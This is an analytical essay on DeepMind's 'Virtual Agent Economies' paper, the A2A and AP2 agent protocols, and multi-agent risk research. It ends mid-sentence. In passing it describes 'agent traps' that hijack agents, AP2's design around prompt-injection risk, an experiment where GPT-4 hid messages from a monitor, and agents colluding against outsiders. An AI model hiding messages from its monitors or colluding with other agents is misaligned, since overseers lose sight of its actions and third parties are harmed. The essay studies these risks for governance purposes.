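# DeepMind's "Virtual Agent Economies" Proposal: Its Reception, the Commerce Protocols Around It, and Whether Its Sandboxes Can Work

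## What the paper proposed and how readers responded

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, including purchases and negotiations, with little human direction. In September 2025, seven researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper about what happens when large numbers of agents trade with one another. It argues that agents are beginning to form their own economy, and that people should design its rules now, before it grows by accident. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments and no data on what agents buy and sell. It draws on economics, computer science and political philosophy to describe the problem and sketch institutions that might help.

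"Virtual Agent Economies" describes a scenario in which two people each ask a personal assistant to book a holiday, and both assistants try to reserve the same room for the same night through a third agent that handles the booking. One traveller cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants know these preferences and what else their users want done, so they bargain. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use. The assistant that gave way later spends the money on a request its user cares about more. Elsewhere in the paper, robots pay each other for errands, and research agents pay for access to another organisation's tools and data. Each of these trades is harmless enough, but the paper is concerned with their combined effect when they happen too fast for people to follow.

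### The sandbox economy and its default path

Tomašev and colleagues define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, whether or not anyone designed or enclosed it. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. The origin is emergent if the economy arises unplanned as people adopt agents, or intentional if somebody builds it on purpose. Permeability is the extent to which the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other. Origin and permeability vary independently, which gives four combinations.

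| | Permeable | Impermeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Emergent** | Personal assistants start to shop, book and bargain in ordinary markets | Agents trade mostly among themselves because dealing with humans proves awkward in practice |
| **Intentional** | A supervised pilot lets agents manage the energy grid of a university campus | Agents meant for a high-risk sector first trade in a sealed test environment |

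"Virtual Agent Economies" mentions the emergent and impermeable case only briefly. It also concedes that a perfectly sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be worth running. Permeability is therefore a matter of degree, and the interesting choices lie between fully open and fully sealed. Guardrails can make an agent economy less permeable, but how well they insulate the rest of the economy depends partly on what share of all economic activity passes through agents.

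"Virtual Agent Economies" mainly argues that the world is heading for an agent economy that is both emergent and permeable. At the extreme, this would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. The paper points to the rapid spread of agents and to new technical standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol begun by Google that lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks. It also argues, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, that permeability results from many people's choices and not from any single actor's, so reducing it means solving a collective action problem. A company that walled off its own agents would presumably lose business to one that did not, and the economy as a whole would stay open.

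This forecast seems reasonable, but it is a guess. "Virtual Agent Economies" explicitly treats it as an assumption and gives no measure of how much trade agents conduct or how fast that trade is growing. The paper's account of permeability is also in some tension with itself, since it describes permeability as the "critical and controllable design variable" but also says that nobody in particular controls it. These claims can both be true only if firms and governments can coordinate, and the paper treats the difficulty of coordinating as a reason to expect the default.

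"Virtual Agent Economies" describes several specific risks of that default. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs helped set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and a comparable accident among agents could spill into the real economy if nothing separated the two. Negotiation could speed up as share trading did, with each user wanting an assistant that haggles faster than everyone else's. More capable assistants already get better deals for their users in early negotiation experiments, so wealthy people could buy better agents and use them to become wealthier. The paper also describes "agent traps", which are web pages or inputs designed to hijack an agent and perhaps empty its owner's account. Agents could also do work that people now do for wages, which the paper calls perhaps the most significant risk of a permeable sandbox.

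### The designs and the five recommendations

The paper proposes several possible designs. An auction would give every user the same budget and let agents bid on their behalf for shared resources such as computing power. An agent currency, which only agents would use, would partly separate their high-speed dealings from ordinary money. A mission economy, an idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, would set the rewards in an agent market so that agents work towards an agreed public goal. Community currencies would do something similar for a town or a group with a common interest. Verifiable credentials, signed digital certificates whose issuer and contents another party can check, would let agents prove their identity and track record. "Proof of personhood" would tie certain benefits to a unique human being, so that nobody could use fake accounts to collect them repeatedly. Zero-knowledge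 proofs, a cryptographic technique, would let an agent show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget. AI monitors would watch the market at machine speed and pass the hardest cases to people.

The authors close with five recommendations:

1. Lawmakers should settle who is liable when agents cause harm, and should treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation.
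2. Developers should adopt open standards, so that agents from any maker can find one another, negotiate and transact securely.
3. AI monitors should freeze suspect agents or transactions automatically, with human experts reviewing the difficult cases and tamper-proof records supporting both.
4. Regulators, companies and academics should run small pilots on well-defined tasks, such as managing a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water.
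5. Governments should train people to work alongside AI and should strengthen the safety net, for example through portable benefits or a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold.

The paper's most distinctive ideas, an agent currency and an equal-budget auction, appear in its five recommendations only as things a pilot might test. A reader could reject both and still accept nearly all of the recommendations, which may partly explain why the paper has provoked so little argument.

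### The first readers

The paper received little coverage in the weeks after publication. Decrypt, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, reported on it on 16 September 2025, as did the Chinese technology press around that time, and an economics blog shared a summary. No major newspaper seems to have covered it. Decrypt was probably interested because "Virtual Agent Economies" lists "blockchain" among its keywords and suggests using the technology for several jobs, including dividing credit among agents and keeping records.

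Decrypt presented the paper as a dystopian warning, and parts of the text support that reading. "Virtual Agent Economies" warns of a possible "algorithmically-enforced class structure", and its last page describes agents as actors that existing systems cannot absorb without fracturing. But each of its six thematic parts covers opportunities as well as challenges. The paper expects agent markets to speed up science, coordinate work on problems like climate change, and possibly divide some resources more fairly than markets do now. Its warnings are mostly about an agent economy that arises unplanned and stays wide open, which is one of the cases in its table. A news report that omits the other cases also omits the paper's argument for designing an agent economy.

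The most prominent response was *Summary of a new DeepMind paper*, a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution. Nearly all of it is quoted from Rohan Paul's nine-paragraph summary of the paper. Cowen adds a line crediting the authors and one sentence of opinion, saying it would be a shame if economists neglected "perhaps the most important (and interesting) mechanism design problem facing us". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out which rules would lead self-interested participants to produce a desired outcome. Cowen doesn't say whether the auction, the mission economy or anything else in the paper is a good answer to the problem.

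Many of the people who know the paper through that post will really know Paul's version. It is mostly accurate, but three departures matter.

Paul describes the sandbox economy as a controlled space that Tomašev and colleagues suggest building so that agents can trade without harming the wider economy. "Virtual Agent Economies" also uses the term for the uncontrolled default, and Tomašev and colleagues explain that they chose it partly to compare that default with the alternatives. Paul takes the question to be whether to build a sandbox, while they think one is coming anyway and ask what kind it will be. Their wording is partly to blame for the confusion. They say that the word "foreshadows" their intention to keep agents safe, they write in the conclusion of "introducing" new agent markets as sandbox economies, and in the fourth recommendation they use "regulatory sandbox" in its ordinary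 sense of a supervised trial.

Paul also says that the proposal would give all agents equal starting budgets, but "Virtual Agent Economies" proposes an equal budget for each user. A budget for each agent would reward whoever ran the most agents, which is the kind of advantage the scheme is supposed to remove. The paper calls for proof of personhood for some allocations for the same reason.

Finally, Paul lists the risks as agents that negotiate too fast for people to follow, scams, and domination by powerful groups, but leaves out the loss of jobs. Paul also omits the recommendations on liability, pilots and the safety net. The resulting version is about market engineering, which would probably appeal most to Cowen, but it is narrower than the original.

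### What economists were asking in the same month

Economists were already studying the subject. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Andrew Koh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cover many of the same topics in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter dated 6 September 2025 that Tomašev and colleagues cite. Hadfield and Koh ask whether the standard results of economics still hold when the market participants are machines.

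Hadfield and Koh start from the welfare theorems, which prove that competitive markets, under certain conditions, leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. The proofs assume that buyers choose what they want. An assistant that shops for someone works from an incomplete description of that person's wants, so its choices diverge from the person's preferences. The person may then get a worse basket of goods. The combined errors of many assistants may also push prices away from what people value, so that prices no longer carry the information that makes markets useful. Hadfield and Koh say this second harm would not occur if each buyer were too small to move prices much and the assistants' mistakes were independent of one another and averaged out to zero.

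The DeepMind auction depends on the same independence. Tomašev and colleagues expect fair prices to arise inside the sandbox from the bids of many assistants, with each bid ideally reflecting how much a user wants something. If most people's assistants ran on a handful of models, their mistakes would plausibly be biased in the same direction, and equal budgets would not correct them. But Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which AI shoppers' distorted choices lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

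"Virtual Agent Economies" gives little space to the chapter's other hazards. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so. The chapter's evidence comes from simulations and from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Bargaining could also go wrong if people choose what their agents will care about before the agents bargain over some gain from trade. Each person has a reason to send an agent that is less desperate for a deal, and if everybody does so, deals that would have benefited both sides may fall through. In the bleakest case, a model by Ely and Szentes, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly tell sound machines from "mutants" that multiply faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The agent economy in this model no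 longer serves humans at all, whereas Tomašev and colleagues mainly fear one with too many connections to the human economy.

The chapter also raises hopeful possibilities. Agents might be able to read each other's source code before they act, which would let them make commitments that humans cannot. In theory, this makes cooperation a stable outcome even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two self-interested players both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

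In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) approach the subject through transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who used these costs to explain why firms exist. They ask when a person would want an agent, given that it saves effort but may make worse choices than the person would. They also ask whether platforms will supply the agents themselves or have to admit agents that work across many platforms. They point out that easy searching and messaging can congest a market, for example by letting everyone apply for everything.

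Hadfield and Koh ask whether markets of agents still work as theory predicts, and Shahidi and colleagues ask who will adopt and supply the agents. Tomašev and colleagues ask how open the boundary between the human and agent economies should be, and what public purpose an agent market might serve. "Virtual Agent Economies" is the least formal of the three works, and it depends on the other two more than its early coverage suggests, because a well-chosen boundary does little good if the market's prices are meaningless.

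### The authors' views in 2026

DeepMind returned to the paper's subject in June 2026, in a podcast episode called "When millions of AI agents meet". The podcast directory moon.fm dates the episode to 23 June and lists three papers as further reading: *Virtual Agent Economies*, *Intelligent AI Delegation* from February 2026, and *Distributional AGI Safety*, which it dates to May 2026. According to the timecodes, the part on building an agentic economy takes up just under four of the episode's nearly 43 minutes, compared with eleven for agents in science and about seven each for delegation and security. The part after the economy one is titled "Cognitive monoculture", which sounds close to the problem of shared mistakes.

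The next day Montti (2026) reported on the episode in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*, an article for Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers. The headline is stronger than the remark behind it. According to the article's description, a senior staff research scientist at DeepMind said that any system at scale will naturally fail. Engineers say similar things about most large systems, and it was hardly an admission in June 2026. Nine months earlier, Tomašev and colleagues had listed the known flaws of current agents, including made-up answers, flattery of users and vulnerability to manipulation, and had said that guardrails must allow for them. They had also stated that the opinions in the paper were their own and not necessarily their employer's.

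By then, however, the researchers and the company were less far apart. On 11 June, in *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), Google DeepMind itself announced a research fund of up to $10 million with several partners. Heaven reported, in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, that Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, sees a whole new class of risk in agents that take instructions from other agents. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) This was probably the widest attention the general worry has received, but it went to the risk and the money rather than to sandbox economies.

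Julian Jacobs, one of the seven authors, followed up on the fifth recommendation in July 2026 with Alex Imas, DeepMind's director of AGI economics. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI, judging each by its effects on people's welfare and agency, whether it would hold up across different futures, and whether governments could carry it out. A longer study that DeepMind lists under the same title covers 24 interventions and favours a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, which the 2025 paper included in a list of examples. The study's rankings come from an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents, so they are structured judgements rather than tests of the policies.

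Cowen's hope that economists would take up the problem has come true at least inside DeepMind. In an October essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that tests of single AI systems leave out much of what matters, and that the large economic changes come when agents' ability to coordinate passes certain thresholds. Koh is apparently the same economist who wrote with Hadfield, and Shane Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind. Their subject is close to that of the 2025 paper, but they focus on when the transformation arrives rather than how to contain and steer it.

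Outside DeepMind, the signs of uptake are weaker. The fund's partners, who include Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, have committed to studying how agents interact, but they could do that without using the paper's terms "sandbox economy" or "permeability". Direct criticism is even rarer, and no sustained rebuttal of the paper seems to have appeared.

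## Agent communication and payment protocols compared with the proposal

Some of the open standards that "Virtual Agent Economies" recommends already existed when it came out. Tomašev and colleagues cite two of them, A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), as signs that an agent economy is coming. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Tomašev and colleagues add that a large market needs reliable authentication and billing as well as communication standards. Four days after the paper appeared, Google announced a protocol for payments. Together, these protocols now provide a fair amount of the infrastructure that the paper called for, but they implement almost none of its more unusual ideas.

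### How agents find one another and exchange work

A2A standardises how one agent hands work to another. Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, describes an exchange built from four objects: a card, a message, a task and an artifact.

1. An agent's operator publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on the operator's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
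2. A second agent reads the card and sends a message with a request, such as planning a route that avoids tolls.
3. The receiving agent can answer a simple request immediately. For longer jobs it opens a task with its own ID and reports changes in the task's status. A task can pause while the agent waits for more information or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
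4. The agent returns the finished work as an artifact, which might be a document or a set of data.

An agent that makes a request through A2A never sees the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This is the main difference from MCP, which an agent uses to operate a tool, such as a database. With A2A, it delegates a job to another agent that works out how to do it. Agents often use the two protocols together. A personal assistant could ask a booking agent for a room through A2A, and the booking agent could look up free rooms through MCP.

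None of A2A's four objects is a price, a bill or a payment. A message can contain an offer of money, but both sides need something else to make the offer binding.

### How AP2 authorises a payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with billing and part of the authentication problem. Google announced it on 16 September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. A launch with that many partners presumably took months to prepare, so the paper is unlikely to have prompted it, even though the two appeared close together. AP2's specification doesn't mention "Virtual Agent Economies", and neither do the 2026 announcements about the governance of AP2 and A2A. Any influence between A2A and the paper went from the protocol to the paper, which cites A2A and appeared five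 months after Google released it.

Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted page. When an agent buys instead, the merchant can't tell whether the user wanted the purchase, and it's unclear who should bear the loss if something goes wrong. AP2 addresses this with mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The first version had an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate for the payment. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, reorganised these into two kinds and added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is away.

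AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the amount, the recipient and the card or account. The payment mandate goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the "credential provider", which is typically the user's digital wallet. Either kind can be closed, meaning it authorises one specific purchase, or open, meaning it sets conditions that a later purchase has to meet, such as a maximum price.

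In AP2, the merchant always signs the final basket, but who signs the closed mandates for it depends on whether the user is present. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates themselves. If they plan to be away, they sign open mandates beforehand that identify the agent's key, and the agent later uses that key to sign the closed ones. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user after getting their consent, but merchants then have to trust the provider.

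AP2 users give their approval on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. AP2's designers require this because they think nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary software to perform all the important checks.

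The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket it signed. If the user was away, the merchant also checks that the basket meets the user's conditions. The credential provider and the network check the amount and the recipient before releasing a payment token, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. These checks can show that a purchase falls within what the user approved, but not that it was a good purchase.

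AP2 also supports payment in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Agents can make these payments through x402, a standard for cryptocurrency payments, and the AP2 project publishes a sample purchase that does so. The documentation lists closer alignment with x402 as future work. Payment mandates state every amount in a currency from ISO 4217, the standard list of three-letter codes such as USD, so a stablecoin is effectively another way to pay a dollar price. A newly invented agent currency would have no code on that list, so a mandate could not state a price in it.

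### Booking the holiday room

The paper's holiday example shows how far this gets. Call the traveller who wants the beach Ana and the other one Ben, and suppose that both are busy at work while their assistants try to book the room. Following the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, Ana's booking would go roughly like this (the prices are made up):

1. Ana asks for a room near the beach for no more than $300. Her assistant drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and she reads the conditions on her phone and signs with a fingerprint.
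2. The assistant finds the booking agent through its A2A card and asks for a room.
3. The booking agent offers the room for $280, and the booking company signs the offer.
4. The assistant signs closed mandates for that offer. It sends the payment mandates to Ana's wallet provider, which checks them and returns a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandates to the booking company, which checks them and starts the payment.
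6. The company and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Ben's assistant follows the same steps, and whichever assistant finishes first presumably gets the room. AP2 has no step in which the assistants find out that they are competing.

Even Ana's original request is awkward to express in AP2, which defines only two conditions for an open checkout mandate: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items, each with an ID. Neither covers "near the beach", so her assistant would have to list particular rooms in advance, or developers would have to define a new type of condition. A merchant that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, but can then ask Ana to come back and approve the booking herself.

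In the paper's version, the assistants bargain, and Ben's pays Ana's to give way. A2A could carry the bargaining if both assistants published agent cards and could find each other. The payment is harder because an AP2 payment mandate has to name a merchant as the recipient and refer to a basket that the merchant has signed. Ana's assistant would have to act as the merchant and sell Ana's withdrawal, and Ben would have to have approved terms that allowed this purchase before he left. Somebody could probably build this, because AP2 lets one party play several roles, but Ana would also need a stablecoin wallet or a way to receive card payments. The current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

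AP2 also gives Ana's assistant no way to save its compensation for a later request. A mandate lets an agent spend from its user's card or account, but it doesn't give the agent a balance of its own.

### The paper's requirements and what the protocols supply

| Requirement | What the paper asks for | What A2A and AP2 supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open standards | Agents from any maker can find one another, negotiate and pay | Discovery, delegation and payment, but no standard way to negotiate |
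| Identity | A lasting identifier for each agent, independent of any central authority | Signed agent cards in A2A and a key for the agent in AP2 |
| Credentials | Signed certificates of an agent's track record | Signed certificates of a user's permission |
| Audit trails | A tamper-proof record of all agent actions | Signed mandates and receipts for each purchase |
| Tiered oversight | AI monitors, automatic freezes and human review | Automatic checks on each purchase, with some cases returned to the user |
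| Insulation | Partial separation from ordinary money | None by design |
| Equal budgets | The same starting sum for every user | None; users set limits on their own money |

AP2's credentials resemble the proposal's less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a marketplace that certifies that a seller has completed its past deals, so that future buyers can check the certificate. An AP2 mandate certifies that Ana allowed this agent to spend up to $300, but it doesn't show the merchant whether the agent is honest or competent. AP2's designers left this out deliberately. They wanted to constrain agents so that nobody would have to trust them, and they leave it to other protocols to help merchants who want to deal only with known agents. This is a sensible way to secure a single purchase, but it doesn't create the reputations that the proposal relies on to reward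 good behaviour. Somebody could use AP2's signed receipts to build a reputation system.

The protocols come closer to the proposal on identity. The first stable version of A2A, from March 2026, added signed agent cards so that an agent can check whose card it is reading. But a card normally sits on the website of the agent's operator, which ties the agent's identity to that operator's domain. "Virtual Agent Economies" favors identifiers that an agent or its owner controls and can take from one platform to another.

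AP2's records are good evidence of what a user approved and what a merchant sold. They are less useful for working out why something went wrong, which is one of the reasons the paper gives for audit trails. If Ana's assistant had bargained badly, the mandates would show the final price but not the bargaining. A2A hides agents' inner workings from each other, so an investigator would need logs from each company involved. AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them in a dispute.

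The oversight gap is larger, because neither A2A nor AP2 assigns anyone to watch the whole market for signs of trouble, which the paper's AI monitors are supposed to do. A merchant or wallet provider can bring the user back to settle a doubtful case, a bank can ask for extra verification, and a card network can rule on a dispute afterwards, but these checks deal with one transaction at a time.

### Whether the protocols make the economy more permeable

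The paper's call for open standards is in tension with its interest in insulating the agent economy from the human one. An agent that can pay any merchant in dollars is highly connected to the human economy. The specifications suggest that A2A and AP2 meet the call for interoperability but also make the agent economy more permeable, because they make it easier for agents to spend ordinary money. The AP2 documents don't discuss permeability, and confirming this inference would require data on what agents buy.

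A defender of AP2 could reply that mandates and spending limits are gates. Tomašev and colleagues count guardrails as a way to reduce permeability, and AP2 lets a user cap the price of a purchase and the total of repeated purchases, restrict the agent to certain merchants, and set an expiry date. According to AP2's documentation, these restrictions limit the damage even if an attacker manipulates the agent. Without AP2, many people would probably let agents buy things through ordinary web pages with fewer checks.

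This reply is mostly right about individual users, but the gates have gaps. AP2 forbids a shopping agent from using one open mandate for several overlapping purchases, but it doesn't require payment firms to reject duplicates. A total budget works only if someone keeps a running total of spending. The protection is also optional under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the whole shopping process. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a merchant must insist on a mandate only when both the merchant and the shopping platform support the AP2 extension.

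The reply is much weaker against failures that spread through many agents at once, and keeping such failures out of the human economy is one of the paper's main reasons for insulation. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If a million people left that instruction, one price cut could trigger nearly $100 million of orders within seconds, and every order could pass every check. This would be a nuisance in the shoe market, but it could be serious in a market for something essential. Mandates seem to protect well against theft and error but poorly against this kind of contagion. Card networks or wallet providers would probably have to limit the combined total, since they handle many users' payments at once.

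### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

Google has handed both protocols to industry bodies. It donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and also oversees MCP.

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that its payments working group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, would base new specifications on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. The resulting standard may differ considerably from AP2. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

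These arrangements are relevant to the paper's claim that reducing permeability is a collective action problem. Competitors have evidently coordinated on agent standards, but they did so to connect agents, and each can expect to profit from those connections. Card networks have no obvious reason to put the same effort into an agent currency that would bypass their cards.

Most published adoption figures measure support rather than use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gave the same figure in August. Ghumare adds that about 25,000 developers have starred the specification on GitHub, which is roughly equivalent to bookmarking it.

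The Agentic AI Foundation's list of deployments is more informative, although the foundation hosts the protocol. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants so that people can start messages and calls through them. The cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon also support A2A. The phone deployments are large, but in them one agent hands a job to another and the two don't trade.

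There is less evidence about payments. Neither Google nor the FIDO Alliance seems to have published a count of purchases made through AP2. The FIDO Alliance's announcement cites a forecast that agentic commerce could reach $5 trillion a year by 2030, but attributes it only to "some analysts". According to AP2's documentation, the protocol is expected to become critical "in the near future", once purchases are truly agentic. The protocols therefore only partly support the paper's forecast. They show that large companies expect agents to trade and are preparing for it, but not that agents already trade much.

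The best-known rival to Google's protocols is the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. It also dates from September 2025 and standardises how an agent checks out with a merchant. UCP is closer to that protocol than to AP2, since it handles the wider purchase and can use AP2 for authorisation. Among the card networks, Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2, while American Express has its own developer kit for agentic commerce. The rivals also cooperate, with staff from OpenAI, Google and the pharmacy chain CVS Health chairing the FIDO Alliance's working group on agent authentication.

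If these efforts fail to converge, agents may be able to deal only with merchants on their own platform, creating the "walled gardens" that the paper warns about. That would be bad for competition, but it might slow the spread of failures between groups of agents. Tomašev and colleagues say separate community currencies have the same advantage, but they don't say how much of it they would give up for open standards.

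## The proposal and research on multi-agent risk

A failure that spreads from one group of agents to another is an example of multi-agent risk, which is harm that arises from the interaction of several AI agents and may not be visible in any one of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British nonprofit, published a long survey of such risks, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), in February 2025, seven months before "Virtual Agent Economies" appeared. It describes three ways groups of agents fail and seven factors that make failure more likely.

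Three of the survey's 44 authors also wrote the DeepMind paper. Joel Leibo was a major contributor to the survey, Matija Franklin a minor one, and Iason Gabriel an adviser. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the handbook chapter on agent economies, was another adviser. The overlap shows that the DeepMind team knew this research well, but they may not have agreed with all of it, since the survey's authors did not have to endorse every claim.

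### Three failures and seven risk factors

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring a move to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

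Conflict is a failure between agents whose goals only partly overlap. It covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. For example, two assistants are in conflict if they haggle over a holiday room until a third customer takes it. The survey's example is a test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time.

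Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms people outside it. In the German petrol case that Hadfield and Koh also discuss, pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed.

The seven risk factors can contribute to any of these failures. Tomašev and colleagues don't organise their proposals around them, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

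| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Closest remedy in "Virtual Agent Economies" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Agents deceive one another or bargain badly because some know things that others don't | Verifiable credentials |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or links alters how the whole group behaves | Separate currencies that isolate failures |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour traits such as aggression or deceit | Reputations that reward good conduct |
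| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Automatic freezes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss good deals because they can't rely on promises, or use binding promises as threats | Smart contracts, which enforce agreements automatically |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Liability for the group as a whole |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once or exploit the links between them | Proof of personhood |

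### The flash crash and high-frequency negotiation

Tomašev and colleagues cite the survey when discussing the unpredictable behaviour of large groups of agents, the advantage wealthy users get from more capable agents, and the 2010 flash crash.

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, helped push trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. "Virtual Agent Economies" says these programs "triggered" the collapse. But according to later research cited in the survey, they contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market and did not cause it.

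If fast agents mostly amplify shocks, a shock could start in the human economy, enter the agent economy and return larger. A sandbox would then have to insulate each economy from the other, whereas the paper mostly discusses problems spreading from the agent economy to the human one.

"High-frequency negotiation" is the paper's name for the race between assistants to haggle faster. Tomašev and colleagues think this could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is today. They see some good in it, because the extra computing power would go into working out what people want and reaching agreements. Their main worry is inequality, since an advantage in each negotiation adds up over a great many of them.

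Fast bargaining would not necessarily cause crashes, because it lacks several features of share trading. Shares in a company are interchangeable, everyone can see the latest price, and a buyer can resell almost immediately. One program's sale can therefore lower the price that other programs track and prompt them to sell too. When Ana's assistant haggles over a hotel room, other assistants don't see the offers, and Ana plans to use the room rather than resell it. A bad deal would cost her money without prompting others to sell.

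The analogy works better where prices are public or money can move quickly. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million, which was harmless because nobody had to buy it. A run on bank deposits would be more worrying, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that assistants constantly searching for better savings products could cause one.

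An agent currency could also supply the missing features. Its units would be identical, and if agents could freely exchange them for dollars, the units would have a public price and be easy to resell. The paper's main tool for insulating the human economy could therefore create some of the conditions for a crash. Tomašev and colleagues do call for regulating these exchanges, possibly with human oversight.

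Private bargaining between agents may be more dangerous than share trading in one respect, because there is no central place to halt it. A stock exchange can halt trading, as happened in 2010.

### What the paper adds and what it leaves thin

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems. The DeepMind paper mainly adds the idea that a market can steer agents as well as expose them to risk. Suppose an agent answers a user's question with help from a second agent, which relies on a third. The user deals only with the first, but Tomašev and colleagues propose passing credit back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was. Every agent would then have a reason to do good work and to specialise. They also cite a traffic model by Geffner and colleagues in which the best overall result requires competition among planners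 and can't be reached by central control of most vehicles.

The survey covers earlier research on steering agents through incentives. According to the survey, these methods had worked only with fairly simple agents and had not carried over to agents built on language models. It also describes a result by Paes Leme and colleagues on second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. This rule is supposed to make honest bidding the best strategy, but automated bidders that adapted to one another could still fail to settle on bids that matched their real values. The equal-budget auction in "Virtual Agent Economies" also relies on honest bids, so it could have a similar problem.

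The paper's biggest gap is collusion, which its main text doesn't seem to discuss. This is odd because three of its authors had worked on a survey that treats collusion as one of three basic failures. Tomašev and colleagues mostly present cooperation between agents as desirable, and hope for an economy where "emergent collaboration is a feature, not a bug". But assistants that agreed not to bid against each other in the auction would also be collaborating, at the expense of everyone outside the group.

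Collusion could also undermine the proposed oversight. The paper's AI monitors would look for fraud, manipulation and systemic risk, and might catch some collusion. But in an experiment by Motwani and colleagues that the survey describes, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. A tamper-proof record would preserve such messages, but they would look innocent. Pricing algorithms that collude without an agreement leave no messages, so monitors would have to study the prices. Market rules might also help, because Cartea and colleagues found that making sellers choose from a coarser set of prices can obstruct collusion. DeepMind's later paper *Distributional AGI Safety* does address collusion.

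### Two simulated market failures

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested how language models behave when they run competing businesses. In the first of its two simulated markets, five firms sell an identical good to an average of 30 customers a day for 365 days. A language model sets each firm's price and orders its stock. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 for every unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads, and leaves the market for good if it runs out of cash. Each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest.

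When customers compared three firms, the results differed sharply by model:

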